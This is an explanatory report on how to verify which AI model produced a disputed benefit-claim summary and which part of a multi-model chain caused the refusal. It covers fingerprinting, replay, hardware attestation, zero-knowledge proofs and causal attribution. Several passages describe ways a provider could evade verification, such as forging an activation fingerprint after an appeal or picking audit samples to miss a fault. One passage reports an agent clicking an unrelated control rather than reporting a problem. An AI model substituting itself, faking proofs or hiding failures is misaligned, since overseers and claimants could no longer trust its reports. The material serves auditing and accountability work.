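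The claimant's lawyer could try the same approach by having Company B's large model summarise the letter 19 times with the original prompt. But the comparison replies have to come from about the same time as the disputed one, and the claimant's hearing is more than 11 months after the refusal. In an early run, Tian collected the comparison replies two to four days late, and the test wrongly rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations.

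### What one flagged output is worth

A test with low error rates can still be wrong about half of the outputs it flags. Suppose that 5 percent of requests went to another model, and that a test catches 90 percent of those with 5 percent false alarms. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 came from the other model, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 950 outputs from the expected model, which is 47.5 on average. The chance that a flagged output came from the other model is therefore

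45 / (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49 percent.

The rest of the flagged outputs are false alarms, because outputs from the expected model are so much more common. If the test had a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the chance that a flagged output came from the other model would rise to about 90 percent. A negative result is more informative in this example. Of the 907.5 outputs that the test does not flag, only 5, or about 0.6 percent, came from the other model.

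The same arithmetic applies to the claimant's summary. The router sends one letter in ten to the small model. Suppose a classifier can tell Company B's two models apart with 80 percent accuracy on each model's summaries, roughly the figure that Cai and colleagues cite for models in one series. Out of 1,000 summaries, it would correctly identify 80 of the small model's 100 and wrongly attribute 180 of the large model's 900 to the small model. When the classifier picks the small model, the chance that it is right is therefore 80 / 260, or about 31 percent. That is about three times the initial 10 percent, but the large model is still more likely to have written the summary.

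Running a second classifier on the same summary would add less evidence than it seems to, because an unusual phrase may mislead both classifiers in the same way. If the integrator still had the router and its settings from 3 March, those would probably be better evidence than the style of the text.

### The benefit case, and versions that no longer run

Fingerprinting can help more with the summary than with the other models' outputs. The extractor copies the doctor's words, so its output has little distinctive style. The scorer's output was a rating of 41, and a single number provides almost no evidence of which version produced it.

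Output tests are more useful for the benefit system as a whole. The agency could regularly send a fixed set of fictional letters through the system and keep the results. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's current outputs with its earlier ones to detect changes. This might have shown in early March that the scorer's ratings had shifted, and the agency could then have asked Company D whether it had moved its alias. The agency could also use the comparison to check the model names that providers return with their responses.

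Some tests can also work on old records. The methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Mei and colleagues use ordinary questions and one answer to each, so in principle an expert could apply them to the agency's stored prompts and summaries. Suppose the integrator claimed that every letter in March had gone to the large model, and suppose that model was open-weight and somebody had kept its files. The expert could score 200 of that month's summaries and might find too many that did not fit the model. That would cast serious doubt on the claim, but it would not show which summaries another model had written. Mei and colleagues describe partial substitution as "invisible in any single response".

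An expert who has a retired open-weight model's files and configuration can still produce new comparison texts, but nobody outside Company B can do so with a rented model that the company has withdrawn. A fingerprint taken from the withdrawn model's successor would be a poor substitute, since the two may differ in style or be so similar that a test cannot separate them. The investigator would need outputs saved while the old version was running and a reliable record of which version produced them. The agency's monthly test letters could provide this if the agency sent them to each model by name and kept the answers.

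An agency can also arrange for future texts to carry a mark. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a system in which an auditor assigns each model a secret list of words. A small add-on makes the model use its listed words slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning for the user. The auditor can later test which model wrote a single summary by counting those words, without the provider's logs. The provider has to cooperate in advance, and SUMMARK distinguishes models by family and size, not by dated version. A mark on the reasoning summary also doesn't prove that the same model wrote the main answer.

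Nobody had marked the summary of 3 March. If the logs are gone and Company B has retired both models, an expert with enough saved examples could say at most that the summary reads more like one model's work than the other's. The expert would also have to say how often the other model writes similar summaries, and could not know this without saved examples.

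## Can it be proved that a particular model ran?

An expert who studies the wording of the 3 March summary can only estimate which model wrote it. Replay (running the recorded request again on the same model and configuration) can give stronger evidence, as can hardware attestation, in which a machine signs a statement about the software it ran, or a cryptographic proof of the calculation. Replay can begin after an appeal if somebody has kept the right files, but attestation and cryptographic proof are possible only if the companies set them up before the decision.

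### Why a second run can give different text

To replay the summary, an investigator needs the model's weights, their numerical precision, the sampling settings and the full prompt, including the text that the extractor took from the letter. The small summary model ran at a temperature of 0.2, so its choice of words was partly random. The investigator therefore also needs the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers. If Company B picked a seed and did not keep it, nobody can repeat those word choices exactly.

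At temperature zero, a model always outputs the token with the highest score, so no seed is needed, but the text can still vary between runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when researchers sent it the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero.

This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models handle requests in batches and split up long sums differently depending on the batch size. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and it bases all the later text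 on that choice.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified batch size as the main cause in September 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's explanation that batch size varies unpredictably because server load does. The wording of the claimant's summary may therefore have depended on how many other requests reached Company B in the same second.

Thinking Machines also published replacement code that gives the same result for any batch size, as long as the hardware and the rest of the software stay the same. The code slows the server down, but the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which the output of the whole batch fell by 56 percent when one request that needed a repeatable answer joined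 ten that did not.

Newer methods try to reduce this overhead. *LLM-42* generates text normally, then rechecks only the requests that need to be repeatable, so a provider could use it for benefit claims without slowing other requests much. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the ordinary code and pads batches to a constant shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes batch shape, but guarantees identical results only within one fixed deployment. If Company B had moved to new GPUs by the time of the hearing, the outputs could fail to match exactly even with the right weights.

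### Checks that allow for rounding

An investigator does not need an exact match. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far a text departs from what the model should have written. The verifier feeds the prompt and the existing summary to a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating text. At each position, the copy gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software then adds the random noise gᵢ that the seed produces, multiplied by the temperature T:

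zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The model should have chosen the token with the highest z. If the summary has a different token at that position, the verifier records how far that token's z falls short of the highest. A shortfall of 0.1 could come from rounding, but a shortfall of 6 would be hard to explain by rounding. The verifier averages the shortfalls over the whole text.

When the provider was honest, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly. A summary of a few paragraphs is about that long, so replay can sometimes work on a single text, whereas most statistical tests on outputs need a batch. The main experiments changed one model's settings rather than replacing the model, but a different model's output would normally differ more from the expected text than a compressed copy's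 would.

Smaller changes took more text to detect. Detecting that the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, an honest run on different software differed from the reference about as much as a run with that compression did. An investigator therefore has to decide beforehand which differences count as harmless.

Without the seed, the verifier can only measure how likely the model was to write those words. Detecting some faults this way takes roughly five to ten times as much text, and a dishonest provider can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature.

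Other methods save extra evidence when the model answers. *TOPLOC* stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 2.6 kilobytes for a 320-token summary. A verifier later runs the same text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. *TOPLOC* reports that this detected every changed model, prompt and precision in its tests. Karvonen and colleagues found its single threshold too coarse to detect small changes such as compression. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy of a model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a run deviates from an idealised run at full precision, on the theory that deviations caused by rounding stay within a predictable range and those caused by a swapped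 model do not.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that a matching activation fingerprint shows that a text is consistent with a model, but not that the model generated it. Company B could have written the summary with the small model and, after hearing of the appeal, run the large model over the finished text to produce a matching fingerprint. A timestamp from 3 March would rule out a fingerprint made after the appeal. Token-DiFR also makes this kind of faking harder, because the words have to match the large model's choices under a fixed seed.

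### Keeping old versions

To replay a decision, someone must have kept the model's weights. Storing them is rarely difficult. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes and one with 400 billion takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. Company B would also have to keep the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the settings, and software that can still run the model.

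Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Such a promise protects the evidence but does not oblige a company to run an old model for a claimant. An agency's contract could add that duty, or require an independent custodian to hold an encrypted copy of the weights. The custodian or Company B could then run the replay in front of an expert, so the claimant's lawyer never receives the weights.

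### What protected hardware can sign

Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot normally read or alter. If Company B used such a processor for summaries, the evidence of which model ran would build up in several steps.

When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and settings it loads. The GPU produces its own signed report and opens an encrypted connection to the processor only after the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The server software then loads the weights and adds their hash to the evidence, as in the design in *Attestable Audit* (2026). The processor signs the evidence with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The signed report includes a random number from whoever requested it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

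So far the evidence concerns only the machine. To link it to one letter, the software in the protected area creates another key and signs each response with it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes this step for agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. Each application gets a signed bundle containing hashes of the original document and of the cleaned-up text that the model read, the identity of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the output. An appeal board can check the bundle against a published list of approved models and rules. The benefit agency could use the same format, with the doctor's letter in place of the application.

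The tribunal would still have to trust several parties:

- The chip manufacturer has to protect its keys, because anyone who obtained them could sign false reports.
- The server software has to hash the weights honestly. In *Attestable Audit*, outsiders can check this because the software is open source.
- Somebody has to maintain the list of approved models. Bicakci recommends an independent body, since an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest.

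Physical attacks are the most awkward weakness, because Company B or its cloud host has physical access to the machine and may be the party that the claimant distrusts. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the IT company noze, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its H100 chip is meant to protect against. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that these GPUs control access to their memory but do not encrypt its contents. This lack of encryption threatens the secrecy of the weights more than the truth of the signed report.

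Attested services for language models already exist. Bicakci describes one from Microsoft, with a publicly checkable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. noze reports that Google has described a design for such a service on its own AI chips, and that Anthropic has given an early sketch of one. There is no clear public evidence that a government cloud offers attested language models, so an agency should ask for this feature by name before it signs a contract. It should also measure how much attestation slows its own workload, because the slowdown varies with the length of the text and how the system uses memory.

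### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof does not require trusting a chip. It starts with a commitment, a published value that fixes the model without revealing it. Company B could combine its weights with a secret random number and publish the hash. It could not then substitute other weights unnoticed. Joshua Kroll and colleagues similarly proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that a public agency commit to its decision rule in advance and later prove that it had applied the same rule to each person.

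A commitment can also connect a decision to an earlier audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer commits to a model, the auditor then draws test cases, and the developer proves that the committed model passes. If Company B used the same commitment for its summaries, a tribunal would know that the audited model produced the summary.

The proof itself has to show that the committed model turns a given prompt into a given output. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights. It is feasible because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. Large models consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Suppose a company reports that Y is the product of two matrices W and X, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can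 instead pick a row r of 1,000 random numbers and test whether

rY = (rW)X.

This takes about three million multiplications, and if even one entry of Y is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. This simple test dates from the 1970s and requires the checker to see the matrices. Modern proof systems use related methods on matrices that the checker knows only through a commitment.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In April 2026, Bicakci considered proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, two systems had produced proofs for outputs from models of that size or larger on a single GPU.

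Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for proving which AI model answered a request. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system, which handles up to 16,384 tokens. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) produced proofs for a 70-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors by proving only part of each calculation.

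| System | Largest model tested | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second; 70–95 times normal GPU time | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41–50 times a normal run | No |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama-2-70B, 70 billion | 21 minutes for 5 of 163 parts | No |

The cost is modest. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving a million summaries would cost about $64,000. If Company B made proofs only for the 5 percent of claims that went to appeal, it would pay about $3,200.

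The limited coverage of each proof is a bigger problem than the price. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if somebody cut a summary short, the rest would still pass. A long medical letter with its instructions might also exceed the 1,024-token limit. These criticisms come from Solberg, who built a competing system. Sable checks the whole reply, including the sampling, but is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that it would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only open-weight models. For comparison, the start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens per second on a 31-billion-parameter model in August, but noze points out that outsiders could not rerun its tests.

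FlashProve, Sable and Seal, Then Sample all prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because whole-number sums do not depend on the order of addition. Companies usually run the ordinary version instead. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions preferred the same token at 86.3 percent of positions. If Company B served the ordinary version on 3 March and later proved a result from the whole-number version, the proof would concern a calculation that did not produce the claimant's summary. Lim and Yong make the same point about their own system. To avoid this, Company B would have to serve customers the whole-number version from the start.

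Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead tries to prove the ordinary calculation by checking random samples and allowing for rounding. The provider commits to its hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as the weights, which would cover much of the configuration. But the default settings tolerate faults in up to half of the calculation or half of the generated tokens, so a summary could pass even if another model had written one sentence in four. Lowering the limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as many samples. The published timings for complete proofs are also for much smaller models, such as 450 seconds for one with 0.6 billion parameters.

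Sampling gives weak evidence about a single letter. In Lim and Yong's 70-billion-parameter test, a single faulty part had a 1.9 percent chance of being in the sample. However, their method lets an auditor ask for more parts later, up to all of them, under the original commitments. Company B could commit to its intermediate results on the day and produce the full proof only if the claimant appealed. Someone other than the provider would have to choose the samples after the commitment, because a provider that chose its own could keep trying until the sample missed the fault.

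### Comparing the three methods

| | Replay | Hardware attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prove | The text fits this version and configuration | A machine with these weights signed this output | The committed model gives this output for this prompt |
| Must the provider cooperate? | Yes for rented models, no for open-weight ones | Yes, before the decision | Yes, before the decision |
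| Do the weights stay secret? | Only if the provider or a trusted expert runs the replay | Yes, if the hardware resists attack | Yes with FlashProve, no with Sable |
| Does it work after the event? | Yes, if the weights, prompt, settings and seed survive | Only if the machine signed the output at the time | Only if the provider made the commitment and served the provable version at the time |
| Extra computing | One later run; about 34% more for exact repeats in SGLang | Depends on the workload | About 40 to 95 times a normal run |

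Attestation has an advantage over cryptographic proof for the scorer. Both versions of the scorer might rate this claim at 41, so a cryptographic proof that one of them does would not rule out the other. Song acknowledges that such a proof does not show which machine did what. A signed record from an attested machine would identify the weights it had loaded that morning. This advantage hardly matters for a summary of several paragraphs, since two models are very unlikely to produce the same 300 tokens.

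### The router needs its own proof

Even if Company B can prove that the small model wrote the summary, the claimant may object that the letter should have gone to the large one. The integrator then has to show that version 5.2 of its router gave the letter a difficulty score of 0.31, below the small model's limit of 0.40. It runs the router on its own servers, so it can replay the choice if it has kept the weights and settings. Rounding would not change the outcome at 0.31, but it could at 0.3999.

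Replaying the router cannot show whether a fallback occurred. An attested router could sign a statement that it had waited five seconds without receiving a reply. The statement would justify the router's switch to another model but would not prove that Company B's server was down.

Proofs for separate models must also be linked. Otherwise, the integrator could request summaries from both the large and the small model, pass the small model's summary to the scorer, and show the tribunal a genuine proof for the large model's. To rule this out, the scorer's record must contain a hash of the summary it received, and this must match the hash in the summary model's record. The integrator's code inserts the summary into the scorer's prompt, so that code needs protection too. Bicakci treats attestation across several models as an open research problem. The benefit system would need such attestation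 to work across several companies, some of which have no contract with each other.

### What is left for the claimant

Nobody in the benefit case had published a commitment or set up attested machines by 3 March 2026, and neither can be done retroactively, so replay is the only method left. Suppose Company B used the name "summary-small" for two versions that month and still has both. An expert could run each version over the stored prompt and summary and see which one's choices fit. If the seed survives and the versions differ enough, this could establish which weights the undated name referred to.

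If Company B deleted the old version when retiring it, none of the three methods can identify the version from the summary. Even if Company B had published a hash of the deleted weights, the hash could only confirm that a copy obtained elsewhere matched them.

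## Which model in the chain made the difference?

To find out which part of the system led to the refusal, an investigator has to compare what happened on 3 March with what would have happened if part of the system had been different. Even a complete log of that day would not be enough, because it would record only what happened.

### Replacing one output

The simplest comparison is the but-for test, in which the investigator checks whether the agency would still have refused the claim if this model's output had been different. The investigator keeps every step before the summary unchanged, adds the doctor's missing remark about standing, and reruns the filter and the scorer on the corrected text. If the rating rises from 41 to at least 50, the pass mark, the omission made a difference.

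*CausalFlow* (2026) automates this test for AI agents. A language model proposes several small corrections to a step, and the software reruns the steps that follow. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. The corrections have to be small and true. If a corrected summary falsely said that the claimant met every condition, almost any claim would be approved, and the original summary would look responsible for almost any refusal.

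The choice of replacement also determines what is being tested. Adding the remark by hand tests whether its omission caused the refusal, while giving the extracted text to the large model tests whether the router's choice did. If the large model also leaves out the remark, the omission may still have caused the refusal, but a different routing decision would not have prevented it.

One rerun proves little if the scorer's ratings vary. Suppose the scorer gives a failing rating in 18 of 20 reruns with the original summary, but in only 6 of 20 with the corrected one. The omission then raises the chance of a failing rating from about 30 to 90 percent. If including the omitted remark never lowers a rating, about two-thirds of the failing ratings given with the original summary, (90 − 30) / 90, depend on the omission. The investigator still cannot be sure that this claimant's rating was one of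 them.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a problem with this kind of testing. Rerunning an early step also reruns every random step after it, so a harmless step can seem to matter. If the investigator reruns the chain from the extractor onwards, the small model may happen to include the remark the second time. The refusal would then disappear, even though the extractor had copied the letter perfectly. Shah suggests looking for the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome. All these tests need working copies of the models they rerun.

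### When either flag is enough

In the log, the filter passed the summary. Suppose instead that the agency refuses a claim if either the filter or the scorer flags it, and that both flagged this one. If the investigator removes only one flag, the other still leads to a refusal. Under the but-for test, then, neither flag made a difference, even though the claim would have succeeded with both removed.

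The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" that covers such cases. The investigator first writes the system as equations. Let F be 1 if the filter flags the claim, S be 1 if the scorer does, and R be 1 if the agency refuses it:

R = max(F, S).

On the day, the filter's flag F and the scorer's flag S were both 1. The investigator then looks for a change elsewhere in the system that would make the outcome R depend on F. Setting S to 0 does this, because R would then equal F, so the filter's flag is an actual cause. The scorer's flag is also an actual cause, by the same reasoning. The definition limits which changes the investigator may consider, because otherwise far too many things would count as causes.

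Critics found many counterexamples, and Halpern narrowed the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The investigator may now hold other variables only at their actual values, and so cannot set S to 0 while testing F. Under this definition, neither flag alone is a cause, but the two together are, because removing both would have prevented the refusal.

The newer version also has critics. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) quotes an objection about a gang that kills someone on its leader's orders. Under this version, only the leader counts as a cause, which the critics call "a morally intolerable result". The result would be similar in the benefit system if the filter simply copied the scorer's flag. Removing the scorer's flag would also remove the filter's, so the scorer alone would be the cause. That seems fair for a filter that adds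 nothing, but harder to accept for a person who follows orders.

*Responsibility and blame*, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, treats causation as a matter of degree. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a given part, that part's degree of responsibility is 1 / (k + 1). In an 11–0 vote, five voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The outcome depends on the filter after one change, the removal of the scorer's flag, so the filter's degree is 1/2.

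This calculation assumes everyone knows the facts. For people who acted without knowing them, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a "degree of blame", the responsibility they could have expected given what they knew. Suppose the integrator, when it set up a faulty filter, believed there was a 30 percent chance that the scorer would flag the same claims. Its degree of blame for the filter's flag would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 0.85.

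The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides the whole outcome into shares. The investigator adds the filter's flag and the scorer's flag one at a time, in both orders, and notes which one turns an approval into a refusal. Whichever flag is added first makes the whole difference, so each gets a share of one half when the two orders are averaged.

The next table compares the measures under three rules for refusal. In the last row, the agency refuses only if the summary omits the remark and at least one of the two checks fails to detect the omission.

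| What a refusal requires | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flag | Neither is a cause | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Both flags | Both are causes | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| The omission and a failure by either check | Only the omission is a cause | Omission 1, checks 1/2 each | Omission 2/3, checks 1/6 each |

Shapley shares always add up to the total effect, which is convenient if several companies have to divide a bill. But the shares are the same in the first two rows, although the repairs differ. To save the claim, the integrator has to fix both models if either flag is enough, but only one if the rule needs both flags.

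Shah estimated Shapley values for a failure that occurred only when two steps both made errors. The steps got shares of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the known total of 0.91. The test used an artificial system with a known answer, so it shows that the calculation works but not how well it would work on an agency's logs.

Both approaches depend on choices that somebody has to defend. The Halpern–Pearl account needs the right equations, and leaving the caseworker out of them could change the result. The Shapley value treats every order as equally likely, although the filter always runs before the scorer. It also needs a baseline, because "without the filter" could mean no flag, a random rerun or a better filter. A short chain is manageable to test: five parts have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so testing each one 50 times would take 1,600 runs. A 30-step agent log has over a billion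 combinations, so Shah's software tests only a sample.

None of these measures distinguishes a mistake from a correct action. A filter can cause a refusal by rightly flagging a forged letter or by wrongly flagging a genuine one. To call a part faulty, the investigator also needs a standard for what it should have done.

### Can AI find the faulty step?

Running such experiments on every step of a long log is expensive, so researchers have tested whether AI can find the fault by reading the log. Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Software assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps. The other 58 come from a human-designed system, and the longest has 130 steps. For each run, experts labelled the agent at fault and the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

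*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces a wrong answer back through the steps that supplied its information. The method selects up to four suspects, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by simply asking them to find the error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

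| Method | Agent, human-designed system | Step, human-designed system | Agent, software-assembled teams | Step, software-assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12 | 4 | 29 | 19 |
| Whole log in one prompt, an original 2025 method | 48 | 5 | 60 | 16 |
| Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 74 | 33 | 67 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Zheng and colleagues | 82 | 36 | 67 | 51 |

Zheng and colleagues report top step scores of 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on the human-designed system and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra on the other teams. Their percentages are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 63 runs, so the small leads over Liao and colleagues' results may be due to chance. But the newer models, without any special method, matched a method built around an older model.

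Even in the best results, the identified step is wrong in roughly half of the shorter logs and six in ten of the longer ones. The error should be easier to trace in the benefit system, because it has a handful of steps in a fixed order and an investigator can check each text to see where the remark disappears. The benchmark is a better guide for agencies that let AI agents plan their own work.

More detailed logs seem to make the source of a failure easier to find, though still not obvious. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with the agents' inputs and configurations as well as their outputs. With this full record, an AI investigator found the right agent in 66 percent of cases and the right step in 30 percent, compared with 54 and 17 percent when it saw only the outputs. When it could also rerun the system, it found the right step in 33 percent.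 These tests used older models than those of Zheng and colleagues.

Scores are much higher on artificial errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its developers made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the right step in 91 percent of the benchmark's text runs, but in only 27 percent of natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection. They had far fewer natural failures than artificial ones to train on, which may explain part of the gap.

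Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found another likely reason. In two of the benchmark's systems, which supply over half of its text runs, a simple program found 95 to 100 percent of the injected errors from the wording of each step, without comparing one step with another. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was 99.7 percent accurate. An agency should ask a vendor for results on natural failures before it trusts a tool to explain a refusal.

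### How far experts agree

The labels in these benchmarks are open to dispute. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When cases and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. Many of the uncertain runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own error. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

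In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to a failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on 16 percent of the steps that anyone marked, and 56 percent were marked by only one expert. Agreement can be much better on structured work. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators reached an agreement score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, on customer-service runs and 0.67 on coding runs that averaged 120 steps.

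Some disagreement comes from how the faulty step is defined, so the same complete log can support three defensible answers in the benefit case. Under the Who&When rule, the fault lies in the summary, because it is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the claim. Chen and colleagues instead assign the fault to a later checker if catching such errors was its job, which could mean the filter or the caseworker. Under Shah's rule, the faulty step is the last point at which a different decision would still have changed the outcome, which is the caseworker's signature.

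Sometimes no step made the failure inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found such a step in only 66, or 11 percent. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the task. In other sets of runs, the share with such a step ranged from 0 to 87 percent. Where agents mostly gave up, the step labeled as the point of failure was usually the end of the run by convention, and a rule that always picked the last step matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time without using the run's contents.

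Ma and colleagues avoid the argument over labels by testing repairs. Their software edits a suspected step, reruns the system and checks whether it now succeeds. This fixed 18 to 28 percent of failed runs in one agent framework and 49 percent in another. Different edits could fix the same run, so an integrator can learn from a successful repair what would help, but can't conclude that the edited step was the only cause.

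### Faults between the models

Each model can meet its specification while the combination fails. Suppose the extractor marks words it can barely read as uncertain, as it should. The summary model is instructed to leave out uncertain text, and the scorer treats any limitation missing from the summary as one the claimant doesn't have. The claimant could then lose the benefit because of a doctor's untidy handwriting. Changing any one of the three models would prevent this, so all three are but-for causes, even though each met its specification. The integrator is the obvious place to look for the fault, because it combined them.

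Such failures are common among AI agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that a study of more than 1,600 logs found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which a supervising agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, so a label that names only one of them is misleading.

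Testing parts one at a time can miss a bad combination. Suppose the integrator runs the same fictional letters through four versions of the benefit system and gets these refusal rates:

| | Large summary model | Small summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Old scorer | 20% | 22% |
| New scorer | 21% | 45% |

Switching only the summary model adds 2 percentage points, and switching only the scorer adds 1. Switching both adds 25, so 22 of those points come from the combination. An integrator that had tested each change separately would have approved both. The letter of 3 March went through both the small summary model and the new scorer.

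### Faults that belong to no model

The error may also come from the data, the prompt or the threshold. The agency's scanner might have missed the letter's second page, or the integrator might have told the summary model to use no more than 80 words. An investigator can test these the same way as a model's output, by restoring the page or removing the limit and running the later steps again. If all three summary models drop the remark with the 80-word limit and keep it without, the prompt explains the error better than the small model does.

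Benchmarks tend to leave out failures that the agent did not cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 for this reason. That is sensible for a study of agents, but a tool that must always name an agent would be wrong about all 12. People can tell the two kinds of failure apart fairly reliably. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), two annotators judged whether failures came from the agent or from something else, and their agreement score was 0.71 on software projects.

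### The caseworker's signature

How people respond to a computer's advice partly determines whether a caseworker who opened only the summary and the rating was a real check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and participants anchored on it. In other studies, flight crews cross-checked less when they had automated advice, and dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

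*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on AI advice and four in which they did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that did not find over-reliance all used experts on tasks that suited their jobs, and studies that did find it under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. This is encouraging because caseworkers are also experts doing a familiar task.

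How a claim reaches the caseworker also matters. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the agency asks for a full reading of the letter only when the filter flags the summary, a summary that wrongly passes the filter is also less likely to get a careful human check.

On one view, the caseworker's signature breaks the causal chain. The caseworker had the authority to approve the claim and could have opened the letter, so the refusal was a person's free decision and the models only supplied background. On the opposing view, the signature hides the models' role, because if a caseworker nearly always follows the scorer's rating, the rating effectively decides the claim.

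If the caseworker would have approved the claim after reading a correct summary, the refusal depended on both the omission and the signature, so the but-for test does not force a choice between them. A claim that the signature "breaks the chain" is therefore about responsibility, and the law has its own rules for that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one condition, that the system's behaviour should trace back to a human who understood it and could influence it. The caseworker could influence the outcome but did not know that the summary was incomplete, so the second view fits this log better. It would fit worse if the caseworker had read the whole letter and refused for their own reasons.

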